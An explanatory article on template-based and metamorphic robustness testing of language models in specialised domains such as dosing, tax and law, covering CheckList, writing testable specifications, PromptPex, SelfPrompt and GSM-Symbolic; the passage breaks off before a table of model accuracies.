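# Template-based adversarial test prompts for language models in specialised domains

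## What template-based robustness tests are

A template-based robustness test checks whether a language model keeps answering correctly when the question varies. The tester writes a template, which is a prompt with named slots, and a program fills the slots from lists or by calculation. Each filled template is a source prompt. Code or a language model then applies a perturbation rule, which is a repeatable instruction for altering the source prompt, for example by swapping two letters, rewording a sentence or changing a number. The altered version is the perturbed prompt. Before running the test, the tester defines the expected behaviour, which is the response, or the relation between two responses, that will count as a pass.

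NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, defines robustness broadly as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from an international standard. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of natural language processing (NLP), gives a more precise definition for measurement. A model f learns from inputs x and correct answers y that follow one distribution, D, and is tested on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution, D′. Its robust accuracy is the expected share of test cases in which f(x′) = y′. The new distribution can arise naturally, as when a model that learned from news reports is used on hospital notes, or a tester can create it by deliberately perturbing inputs.

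The tester still has to make most of the decisions. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common intuition that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, then asks which changes, which outputs and how small. It proposes specifying both robustness *of* what (the aspect of performance that must hold steady) and robustness *to* what (the perturbations it must withstand). The aspect that matters depends on the use. A video filter for children should above all never let harmful material through, even if it also blocks some harmless videos, while a shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alerts. "This model's answers to tax questions stay correct under typing errors" specifies both the aspect and the perturbation, so it can be checked in a way that "this model is robust" cannot.

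### Two senses of "adversarial"

Template-based tests are adversarial as testers often use the word, meaning that someone made the input difficult on purpose. The tester wants to know what the model will do when an ordinary user writes something awkward. In computer security, an adversarial input comes from an attacker who wants the system to misbehave. Language model researchers use the word both ways. Wang and colleagues describe "adversarial" benchmark datasets that researchers built from known weaknesses, including a 2017 set by Jia and Liang, who appended a distracting sentence to the passage that a question-answering system had to read.

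Official texts treat robustness and adversarial attacks separately. The European Commission's *Article 15*, the official online text of the AI Act's provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in paragraph 4, and adversarial examples in paragraph 5, along with data poisoning and other attacks by unauthorised third parties. NIST likewise lists robustness under validity and reliability, and adversarial examples under security.

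The same edit can fit either sense, depending on how people choose the inputs. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions typing errors as a means of attack, but a tired nurse typing on a phone can make the same errors by accident. An attacker keeps searching until one input works, while a tester chooses a rule in advance, applies it to many prompts and counts the failures. A 1% failure rate on such a test may be reassuring about everyday use, but it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could find.

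### The oracle problem

A program can generate ten thousand questions in seconds, but knowing the right answers is harder. Software testers call whatever decides if an output is correct an *oracle*, and they call the difficulty of getting a reliable one the *oracle problem*. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To judge that answer, the oracle needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

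In specialised domains, it can be hard to tell what the correct output for a test input is. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) concerns software that applies medical rules to patient data. Each rule can return a pass, a fail, a warning or "not applied", and it is unclear which of the four is right for a randomly generated input.

Language models make testing harder. Terragni (2026) points out in the magazine column *From Untestable to Testable* that a team which adopts a ready-made model never had to collect labelled examples to train it, so it usually has none to test it with. Many prompts also have several acceptable answers, and human labellers may not agree on them. The same prompt can also produce different responses on different runs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that this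 can happen even with settings that always select the most probable next word, because of how the software and hardware work.

A program that fills a template's slots can also calculate the correct answer if the domain has an explicit rule that connects the slot values to the answer. This works for questions about tax bands and filing deadlines, but not for prompts such as "summarise the risks in this contract", where no formula exists.

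### Metamorphic relations

A tester may know how two answers should relate even when nobody can calculate them. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed testing such relations in 1998 and called the method metamorphic testing. Terragni gives the example of a squaring routine. A number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can run the routine on both and compare the results without knowing the square.

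A metamorphic relation states such a link as an implication. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it for any number of inputs; with two, it reads:

R_i(x1, x2) ⇒ R_o(f(x1), f(x2))

Here f is the model, x1 the source prompt and x2 the perturbed prompt. R_i is a relation between the prompts and R_o a relation between the answers. The test reports a failure exactly when R_i holds and R_o does not.

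For a paraphrase, R_i is "x2 is a paraphrase of x1" and R_o is f(x1) = f(x2). Cho and colleagues, who ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests, found a case where a version of GPT-4 broke this relation. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase. "Neutral" was correct, since the man in the first sentence might have been playing at home and not performing, but detecting the inconsistency did not require knowing the correct answer.

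The method is attractive mainly because it saves work. A tester writes the relation once and can then apply it to as many prompts as the program can generate. However, it shows less than a correctness check would. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. The test can also miss an error when the model makes the same mistake in both answers.

The tests also depend on R_i being true. A "paraphrase" that changes the meaning produces a false alarm, a reported failure caused by the test rather than the model. Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". A system that labels sentiment only as positive, neutral or negative should give both sentences the same label, but one that predicts one to five stars could correctly rate them differently.

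### CheckList

The method that brought these ideas together for language was CheckList, from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*. It treats the model as a black box, so a tester needs only inputs and outputs, and it has three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers, aimed at one skill. It resembles a unit test in programming.
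- An *invariance test* perturbs the input in a way that should leave the answer the same, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A *directional test* perturbs the input in a way that should move the answer in a stated direction. CheckList also allows a weaker expectation: after the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment must not become *more* positive.

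CheckList arranges tests in a grid with the types as columns and capabilities as rows. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to begin with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events and the handling of names, and they tell users to add others for their own task or domain. An empty cell prompts the tester to think of a test for it, although some combinations make no sense. Part of the grid for Google's sentiment analysis service, a commercial product that rated text as positive or negative, looked like this:

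| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | n/a |
| Negation | 76.4% | n/a | n/a |

The figures are failure rates. The 76.4% comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", which produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food". The 20.8% is the share of airline tweets whose rating changed when the tester replaced one location name with another. A change counted only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. The 34.6% is the share of tweets that Google's service scored as noticeably more positive after the tester added a negative phrase.

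These numbers depend on the service and the template. Microsoft's service failed 0.8% of the time on the added negative phrases and Amazon's 5.0%, so the problem was largely specific to Google's. On negation, Google's failure rate ranged from 39.6% to 100% across four further tests, depending on how the sentence was built. The 76.4% therefore measures performance on one template and is not a general score for "understanding negation".

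The stronger argument for this style of testing came from two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. They were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences with negation in a standard sentiment benchmark, but still failed simple negation tests. The benchmark missed this basic weakness, probably because benchmark sentences tend to contain other clues to the sentiment.

Two user studies tested whether CheckList helps people other than its inventors. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service spent about five hours with the method, thought up roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20. They reported many bugs they hadn't known about in a product that customers had used and complained about for years. In the second study, 18 people with some experience in the field had two hours each to test a model that detects duplicate questions. On average, participants without help found 2.2 bugs they rated as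 at least serious enough to investigate, those with only the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates and CheckList's tools for filling slots found 6.2.

On those figures, the list of capabilities accounted for most of the increase in serious bugs found. Adding templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but helped people find less than one more serious bug each on average. The evidence is weak, with only six people in each group, and Ribeiro and colleagues observed that people without templates often tested the right idea with too few variations to expose a failure. Still, it suggests that a team should spend its first hour deciding what to test, and only then start generating prompts.

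The commercial results date from November 2019, with similar ones from April 2020, so they don't show how well a current language model reads a negated sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that the method does not cover worst-case security issues, which fits the tester's sense of "adversarial".

### From classifiers to language models

The method has stayed in use longer than the models it was first used to test. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists later methods based on it for hate speech detection, machine translation and clinical text, along with complaints that good templates are complicated to design. In their survey of work up to April 2026, Zheng and colleagues count 70 studies that use metamorphic testing on language models, and they treat CheckList as a pioneer of this approach.

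The three test types carry over to language models almost unchanged, but comparing the answers is harder. A sentiment service returns a label and a probability, which a program can check for equality or against a threshold, whereas a language model returns prose. "0.5 g" and "500 mg" are the same dose, and two different paragraphs of legal advice may or may not give the same advice. The tester's method for deciding whether answers match becomes part of the oracle and introduces its own errors. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends using a language model as judge only alongside other evaluators, such as deterministic checks and human review. Testers can often take the simpler approach of asking questions whose answers are a number, a date or a choice from a list.

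### Why a specialised domain needs its own tests

Terragni notes that general benchmarks rarely match the setting in which a team will use its model. General perturbations have the same problem. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant perturbations depend on the use case. For example, a system that reads CT scans may need to cope with different scanners and radiation doses, which don't matter for other uses. Their argument is conceptual and not backed by an experiment, but it is easy to see why it should hold for text.

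Synonym lists for everyday English can fail in specialised domains, where familiar words have different meanings. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange, so replacing it with "thought" ruins the sentence. Random letter swaps also don't reproduce how people in these domains write. Clinicians abbreviate, traders write "25 bps" for a quarter of a percentage point, and programmers paste in partial error logs.

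The most serious problem is that a tiny edit to technical text can change the correct answer. Adding one letter turns "mg" into "mcg" and divides a quantity by a thousand. In code, replacing "<" with "<=" can make a loop run once too often. CheckList uses a switch of locations as an invariance test for airline tweets, but the same switch in a tax question can change the correct answer because the new location may have different law. The test then needs a different expected behaviour, which only someone who knows the domain can write.

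For example, a prompt might state a dosing rule for a fictional drug (10 mg per kg of body weight, at most 500 mg), give a patient's weight and ask for the single dose. If the patient weighs 30 kg, the answer should still be 300 mg when the question is reworded. If the weight is changed to 60 kg, the answer should become 500 mg rather than 600 mg, because the maximum applies.

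## Writing down what the system should do

Before running a test like the dosing example, someone has to work out the expected answers and write them down precisely enough that nobody has to interpret them case by case.

### From a task to testable statements

"The assistant should give safe dosing advice" is too vague to test, because two people could read the same response and disagree about whether it passes. The tester can make the statement more precise by answering four questions about the task.

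The right answer can depend on who is asking. A nurse may need only the dose, while a parent may also need to hear that a pharmacist should check it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, has separate settings for the general public and for professionals.

The description of what the system should do should list the facts that determine the answer. For the dose, they are the patient's weight, the rate per kilogram and the maximum. For a tax question, they might be income, year and place of residence. An expert should check this list, because the tester will vary anything that isn't on it and expect the answer to stay the same.

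Some details of a prompt can vary without changing the correct answer. In a dosing prompt, the patient's name and the order of the sentences don't affect the dose. These details have to be worked out for each task, because even the date on a contract can determine which version of a law applies.

Some errors matter more than others. If a legal assistant gives a filing deadline that is a week too late, the client may lose the case, while a deadline that is a week too early causes some inconvenience. The tester should write more tests for late deadlines and count those errors separately.

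Every behaviour that a test expects should be based on a written requirement. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a way to build agents, which are language models that use software tools, from written specifications. Under its rules, a test can check a behaviour only if the test's writer can cite the clause that requires it.

Some requirements also can't be tested with prompts. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 56 safety claims from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published about Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that prompts could test only 29 of them. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. The testable claims needed different pass criteria, because a harmful response is evidence against a claim that a model refuses harmful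 requests but is consistent with a claim that it occasionally complies with them.

### The possible expected behaviours

Seven expected behaviours cover most of what a tester in a specialised domain needs:

- *Same answer.* A prompt states a court's rule on deadlines and asks for the last day to appeal. Changing the claimant's name must leave the date the same.
- *Newly calculated answer.* A prompt states a tax of 20% on income above 10,000. When income goes from 30,000 to 40,000, the tax must go from 4,000 to 6,000.
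- *Change in a stated direction.* A model rates a loan applicant's risk from 1 to 10. Nobody can say exactly what the rating should be, but adding a missed payment must not lower it.
- *Any member of a set of acceptable answers.* A programmer asks for an order in which to run jobs A, B and C, where C needs the output of A. Three of the six possible orders put A before C, and any of the three passes.
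- *Correction of a false premise.* A contract requires 30 days' notice, and the user writes, "Since I have to give 60 days' notice, when must I write?" The model must point out that the period is 30 days.
- *Request for missing information.* A user asks how much tax they owe but doesn't state their income. The model must ask for it.
- *Refusal to answer beyond the evidence.* A company report shows that revenue fell but gives no reason. If the user asks why it fell according to the report, the model must reply that the report doesn't explain it.

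Invariance and directional tests cover the first three behaviours. The other four apply to a single prompt, so there is no second answer to compare. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking that the output equals the expected text no longer works when several answers are acceptable. The specification therefore has to list the acceptable answers or give a rule for recognising them.

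Missing information needs particular care because models can respond to it in several ways. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work by Herlihy and colleagues, who found that models hedge, refuse, clarify or question the user when a request leaves something out. For example, if a user asks for a dose without giving a weight, a model might reply, "300 mg, if the patient weighs 30 kg." That might be acceptable in a textbook exercise, but it's risky on a ward, where a busy reader may see only the dose. The tester should decide whether this kind of answer passes before seeing how often the model gives it.

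### The dosing example as a specification

For the source prompt with a patient who weighs 30 kg, the specification could look like this:

| Part of the specification | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asks | A nurse who will act on the number |
| Facts that determine the answer | Weight, rate (10 mg per kg), maximum (500 mg) |
| Correct dose | The smaller of 10 mg × weight in kg and 500 mg |
| Facts that may vary freely | Name, wording, order of sentences, irrelevant details |
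| Most serious error | A dose above the correct one |
| If only the wording changes | Same answer: 300 mg |
| If the weight, rate or maximum changes | Newly calculated answer |
| If the weight rises and the tester can't use the formula | Stated direction: the dose must not fall |
| If the user asks for a weight at which the dose is 500 mg | Acceptable set: any weight of 50 kg or more |
| If the user writes "since the maximum is 600 mg" | Correct the premise: the stated maximum is 500 mg |
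| If the prompt gives no weight | Ask for the weight |
| If the user asks whether the drug is safe with another medicine | Reply that the stated rule doesn't cover this |

It's tempting to replace the formula with a simpler expectation: if the weight changes, the dose must change. This works for some pairs of weights. Going from 20 to 48 kg moves the dose from 200 to 480 mg. But going from 50 to 64 kg leaves it at 500 mg, because the maximum already applies at 50 kg. For a weight of w kg, the dose in mg is:

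d(w) = min(10w, 500)

Two different weights therefore give different doses only if at least one of them is below 50 kg.

The simpler expectation produces false alarms and misses real errors. When the weight changes from 50 to 64 kg, a model that correctly answers 500 mg both times fails the test. A model that ignores the maximum dose and answers 640 mg for the heavier patient passes, although this is the most serious error in the table. Expecting only that the dose does not fall as weight rises avoids the false alarm, but 640 mg still passes. When a formula exists, the tester should calculate the expected answer for every prompt.

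The same problem arises in any domain with caps, thresholds or bands, such as tax allowances and insurance limits. Tests should cover both sides of each boundary and the boundary itself. In the dosing example, this means weights such as 49, 50 and 51 kg, with correct doses of 490, 500 and 500 mg. Rehan's method also calls for boundary cases, such as an order whose value is exactly at the refund limit.

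### Acceptance tests for applications built on language models

In software engineering, an acceptance test checks that a system does what the people who commissioned it need. Recent work applies the idea to language models, usually by requiring the team to write the tests before the prompt. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* describes a cycle with three stages, "red", "train" and "green". In the red stage, the team writes tests that the current system fails. In the train stage, the team makes any kind of improvement, including a simple change to the prompt. The system reaches the green stage when it meets its release thresholds.

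The paper's example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. The assistant must ask a clarifying question when it lacks a necessary fact, support every statement about eligibility with an approved source, and refuse to reveal another employee's protected information. These requirements are sensible, but the paper is a proposal and reports no results. It calls for a controlled comparison with teams that write the prompt first.

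*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) suggests that developers respond to a customer complaint by first writing a test that reproduces the problem and fails, then changing the system until the test passes. This is a practical way to start for a team that has no specification.

Rehan did run experiments. Each specification contains a decision tree that sets out what the agent should do under which conditions. One language model turns the tree into tests:

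1. It writes a basic test for each end point of the tree.
2. It paraphrases the user's message in each test, keeping the expected behaviour the same.
3. It writes pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test.

Another model then edits the agent's prompt until the agent passes a visible portion of the tests. The rest stay hidden and are used to check whether the improvement extends beyond the cases that guided the edits. One of the four agents in the study approves expenses up to a spending cap, so it has much the same boundary problem as the dosing example.

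The procedure produced a prompt that passed all visible tests in 11 of 12 runs. After Rehan revised the specifications, for example by adding a stricter policy, it did so in only 7 of 12. The successful runs passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests for the original specifications and 78% for the revised ones. These averages exclude the failed runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, including test writer and agent, so the results provide little evidence about other models.

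The failures are more useful to someone writing a specification. In two runs, the test-writing model produced tests that contradicted each other. In some failed runs, fixing either of two tests broke the other, which Rehan attributes to ambiguous wording. A request for "top customers", for instance, could lead to one test that expects a clarifying question and another that expects an immediate answer. Rehan's remedy is to put concrete examples next to each vague term in the specification.

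Rehan also checked whether the tests were strong enough by having a model deliberately damage the finished prompt. In one of three runs with a data analysis agent, the visible tests missed a version that made up numbers. A tester can run the same check on the dosing example by telling the model to ignore the maximum dose. If every test uses a weight below 50 kg, the damaged system will still pass them all.

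### How PromptPex extracts a specification

Many teams already have a prompt in use and never wrote a specification. For them, Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, present a tool that works backwards from the prompt. "Prompt" here means a developer's fixed instructions, to which the software adds each new input. Their running example tells a model to label a given word in a sentence with its part of speech and return only the label. PromptPex uses language models for each step:

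1. It extracts an *input specification*, which describes valid inputs. In the example, an input is a sentence plus a single word from that sentence.
2. It extracts *output rules* that a checker can apply to any output without seeing the input. One rule is that the output must contain only the label, with no additional text.
3. It writes an *inverse rule* that contradicts each output rule, such as "return the label along with the name of the part of speech".
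4. It generates tests for each rule and each inverse rule, keeping to the input specification. An inverse rule might lead to a sentence containing "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might tempt the model to return two labels.
5. It runs the tests on the chosen models, and a language model judges whether each output complies with the original prompt.

The developer can read and edit the extracted specification before generating tests. In the example, the input specification reveals that the prompt leaves open whether "ice cream" counts as a word.

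The judge checks whether an answer complies with the rules, not whether it is correct, and this difference matters a lot in a specialised domain. Suppose the fixed instructions contain the dosing rule and the user supplies the patient's weight. PromptPex could extract the rule that the dose never exceeds 500 mg. It could not use the rule that the dose is 10 mg per kg, because checking the dose against that rule requires the weight. An answer of 450 mg for a 30 kg patient would therefore pass, although the correct dose is 300 mg. A team can use PromptPex to find rules about form and limits, but someone still has to add the correct answers.

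### The PromptPex evaluation

Sharma and colleagues tested the tool on 22 public prompts and four models: gpt-oss, which was the most capable, and small versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. (An abstract of an earlier version gives the number of prompts as eight.) For comparison, they asked GPT-5 to write varied and challenging tests from each prompt without extracting a specification first.

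PromptPex's tests produced a higher rate of non-compliant outputs than the comparison tests on all four models, especially on gpt-oss. Tests from inverse rules also produced more non-compliance than tests from ordinary rules on all four models. A model judged almost all the generated tests valid under the extracted input specification.

On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the original prompt. To check whether the rules had missed anything, Sharma and colleagues built a second prompt from the extracted rules and a description of the task, then compared its non-compliance rates with those of the original. The similarity score was 96.8%. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the rules were complete, because two prompts can fail equally often on different inputs.

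The main result has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues treat more non-compliance as a sign of better tests, but a judge that wrongly marks good outputs as failures also raises the figure. In a study of refusals by Moshood and colleagues, people confirmed only 19 of the 312 apparent failures that automatic classifiers had flagged. In the rest, the perturbed prompt had lost the original intent or the model hadn't really complied. Their task was different, so the proportion may not carry over to PromptPex, but a team should read a sample of the reported failures before trusting the count.

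### When the specification leaves something out

The dosing table doesn't include a rounding rule. A patient who weighs 33.3 kg should get 333 mg according to the formula, but a nurse might reasonably expect 330 mg. A tester who notices the gap can fix it by adding one line that either requires the nearest milligram or accepts a stated range. Otherwise, the test will grade answers by a rounding rule that nobody chose.

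PromptPex can help reveal such gaps. When it extracted rules from a prompt for sorting news articles into categories, some of the rules had no basis in the prompt. For example, the prompt didn't cover articles that fit several categories, and the model extracting the rules had filled the gaps itself.

A model under test may also fill a gap correctly, but a team shouldn't rely on it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left different ones out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather, the figure was 22.9%. Specialised domains have many conditional requirements, such as the maximum dose.

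Unstated requirements were also less stable. When Yang and colleagues switched to another version of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. However, putting every requirement in the prompt can also reduce compliance. GPT-4o met requirements about 99% of the time when the prompt listed only one, but averaged 85% when it listed 19. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements and testing all of them, whether or not the prompt states them.

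Sometimes a specification covers a case badly. *SpecEval* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, which tell the assistant to prevent imminent harm without being prescriptive about the solution. Model judges gave low scores to responses that tried to prevent the harm, because the judges applied the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) proposes checking the text of a specification for contradictions without testing any model.

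Disagreement between models can also point to a faulty specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models requests that forced a choice between two values. Judges found that all five models broke OpenAI's rules in 9.7% of the cases where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Many of these cases involved rules that conflicted or could be read in several ways. If several capable models fail the same test in different ways, the tester should reread the requirement before blaming the models.

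### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree even when the specification is clear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a model's response met a stated criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5%. Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in their judgements.

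The type of uncertainty in the prompt made more difference. When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the medical question itself had no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4%, close to the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. This suggests that a tester should first look for a missing fact in the prompt, add it and ask the experts again. Adding the fact won't resolve most disagreements, though, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. The physicians also disagreed in a relatively high 30.0% of cases that tested whether the model sought more context, so testers should agree with experts in advance on the behaviour "request for missing information".

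Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every expert judgement when disagreements remain, instead of reducing them to one correct answer. Otherwise, a benchmark can't distinguish a wrong answer from one that matches the view of a minority of physicians. This requires enough experts to show a pattern, and 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two, so a split gave no majority. A team with two experts can still accept both answers if each expert considers the other's answer safe. If either expert considers the other's answer dangerous, the team should leave the case out of the automatic score until someone with authority over the domain has decided.

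## Building templates and filling their slots

Once the specification gives the correct dose for any weight, a program can generate both the prompts and their answers from a template.

### From one prompt to a template

The tester starts with one complete prompt that someone in the domain could have written:

> A six-year-old in a hospital ward weighs 20 kg. The dose is 10 mg per kg of body weight, up to a maximum of 500 mg. What single dose, in mg, should the patient get?

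Turning this into a set of tests takes eight steps:

1. Write the fixed text, including the form of the answer, which here is a number in mg.
2. Mark the slots. Here they are the patient, the setting and the weight. The wording of the whole prompt acts as a fourth slot.
3. List the values for each slot.
4. Add slot constraints, which are rules that forbid combinations that make no sense together. A model might reasonably query the weight of a 12 kg adult, which would cause a false alarm.
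5. Attach the rule for the answer, here the dosing formula. The program should apply it to the same weight that it writes into the prompt.
6. Generate the prompts, using either every permitted combination or a random sample.
7. Remove duplicates. A random sample can include the same combination twice, and a list may contain both "six-year-old" and "6-year-old".
8. Record the random seed, which is the number that determines the program's random choices. A colleague with the same seed, template, lists and software can then generate the same prompts.

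For the dosing example, the lists could look like this:

| Slot | Values |
|---|---|
| Weight | 12, 20, 48, 50, 64 and 80 kg |
| Patient | A two-year-old, a six-year-old, an adult |
| Phrasing | Four wordings, A to D |
| Setting | Hospital ward, emergency department, family practice, day clinic, field hospital |

The weights include the 50 kg boundary and values on both sides of it. The setting shouldn't affect the dose.

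### How many prompts to run

Filling the slots in every possible combination gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 360 prompts, but most of them pair a patient with an implausible weight. A slot constraint can allow 12 kg only for the two-year-old, 20 kg only for the six-year-old and the other weights only for the adult. That leaves six patient-weight pairs instead of 18, and 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 prompts.

The tester can reduce the number of prompts further with pairwise coverage, which requires every permitted pair of slot values to appear together in at least one prompt. There are 30 pairs of weight and setting, and each prompt contains only one such pair, so the set needs at least 30 prompts. The following arrangement shows that 30 are enough, with each cell representing one prompt and the letter giving its phrasing.

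| Weight | Ward | Emergency | Family practice | Day clinic | Field hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | A | B | C | D | A |
| 20 kg | B | C | D | A | B |
| 48 kg | C | D | A | B | C |
| 50 kg | D | A | B | C | D |
| 64 kg | A | B | C | D | A |
| 80 kg | B | C | D | A | B |

Every row and every column contains all four phrasings. The weight determines the patient, so pairs that involve the patient need no separate handling.

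The smaller set can miss failures that depend on three values at once. Suppose the model fails to apply the maximum dose only when a prompt uses phrasing D and is set in an emergency department. The table has that combination once, for a 48 kg patient whose dose is below the maximum. The model passes all 30 tests, although it would give 640 mg for a 64 kg patient in the same setting. The full set of 120 includes the prompt with the 64 kg patient.

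Running all 120 prompts makes sense for a template this small, unless an expert has to read every response. Pairwise coverage becomes more useful as the number of slots grows. Ten slots with four values each give more than a million combinations, but a few dozen prompts can cover every pair of values. The tester can then add by hand the three-way combinations that the specification marks as dangerous.

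### Where the values come from

An expert's list is usually the best starting point for slot values. A pharmacist, for example, knows which weights go with which ages and which settings sound odd. But such lists tend to be short, and experts may think of typical cases first. The tester should therefore add the boundary values from the specification.

A domain terminology has far more entries than an expert would list by hand. For instance, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an expert-built collection of medical concepts and the relationships between them, can supply rare diseases that a doctor wouldn't think to list. But a terminology may include terms that nobody would type into a prompt, so someone still has to select from it.

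Language models can suggest slot values that fit the sentence. In CheckList's tool, the user replaces a word in a template with a blank, and the language model RoBERTa suggests words to fill it. For "I really {mask} the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user then sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists, because "regret" in a list of positive verbs would give the test the wrong expected answer. Ribeiro and colleagues found that some suggestions needed no sorting, such as the nouns for "This is a good {mask}". In a specialised domain, checking every suggestion is safer, since a drug name that is grammatically correct may be wrong for the disease.

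Knowledge graphs provide both values and the relationships between them. A graph stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). A program can therefore generate a statement and use the graph to check whether it is true.

### Statements from a knowledge graph: SelfPrompt

*SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete test method on such triplets. The program first assigns each triplet one of three labels at random. A triplet labelled "true" stays unchanged. For an "entity error", the program replaces the subject or the object, which might give (Alan Turing, field of work, opera). For a "predicate error", it replaces the relationship, which might produce (Alan Turing, position played on team, logic).

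Next, the method turns the triplet into a sentence, either by filling in a template for its predicate ("[X] works in the field of [Y]") or by having the model under test write one. The source prompt contains this sentence and an instruction to choose the right label for it. The same model then tries to rewrite the sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the model chooses the wrong label. The rewritten sentence goes into the perturbed prompt.

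A filter removes rewritten sentences that are clumsy or have drifted from the original. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable. It measures similarity of meaning by converting both sentences into vectors and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Pei and colleagues rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and require more than 0.69 for fluency and more than 0.60 for similarity. Their formulas imply that a sentence passes if its perplexity is below about 74 and its cosine similarity is above about 0.90. A sentence with one wrong name could still pass, so the filter doesn't guarantee that the label is still correct.

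Pei and colleagues tested eight models on general facts from Wikipedia, medical facts from UMLS and biological facts from Wikidata. They calculated robustness from the accuracy on source prompts, O, and on perturbed prompts, A:

R = sin(π/2 × A × (1 − O^1.7 / 1.7))

On general facts, the larger Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models were always more robust than the smaller ones, but in medicine and biology, the smaller Gemma 2 model scored higher in six of eight comparisons. Pei and colleagues conclude that a team can't infer robustness in a specialised domain from results on general knowledge.

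That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. With three equally common labels, guessing gives an accuracy of 33%. In one set of medical tests, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 38.5% for the larger Gemma 2 model and from 42.9% to 40.8% for the smaller one. Both models started not far above guessing, so neither had much accuracy to lose. Also, if two models do equally well on perturbed prompts, the formula gives a higher score to the one with lower accuracy on source prompts.

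Each model also wrote its own perturbed sentences, so the models were tested on different prompts. On one set of general facts, GPT-4o fell from 58.3% to 43.2%, while GPT-4o mini rose slightly from 60.3% to 61.2%. Pei and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini benefited from its later release, but GPT-4o may have written harder sentences. Teams comparing models should give them all the same prompts.

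Anyone using the method in medicine should also check that the statements meant to be false really are false. If the program changes the disease in a triplet about a treatment, the new statement may be true, because many drugs treat several diseases.

### Calculated answers: GSM-Symbolic

The best-known use of templates with calculated answers comes from school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, ranges for the numbers, and conditions that keep the question sensible, commonly that a division must give a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, for a total of 5,000.

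The checks used by Mirzadeh and colleagues are worth copying. A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template text, that those values met the template's conditions and that its formula gave the original answer. People read ten random versions of each template. After running the models, the team also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since a question that nearly every model gets wrong may be faulty.

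They tested 25 models on the original questions and the generated ones. They also created a set in which each question had an extra clause that looked relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. These are the accuracies for four of the models:

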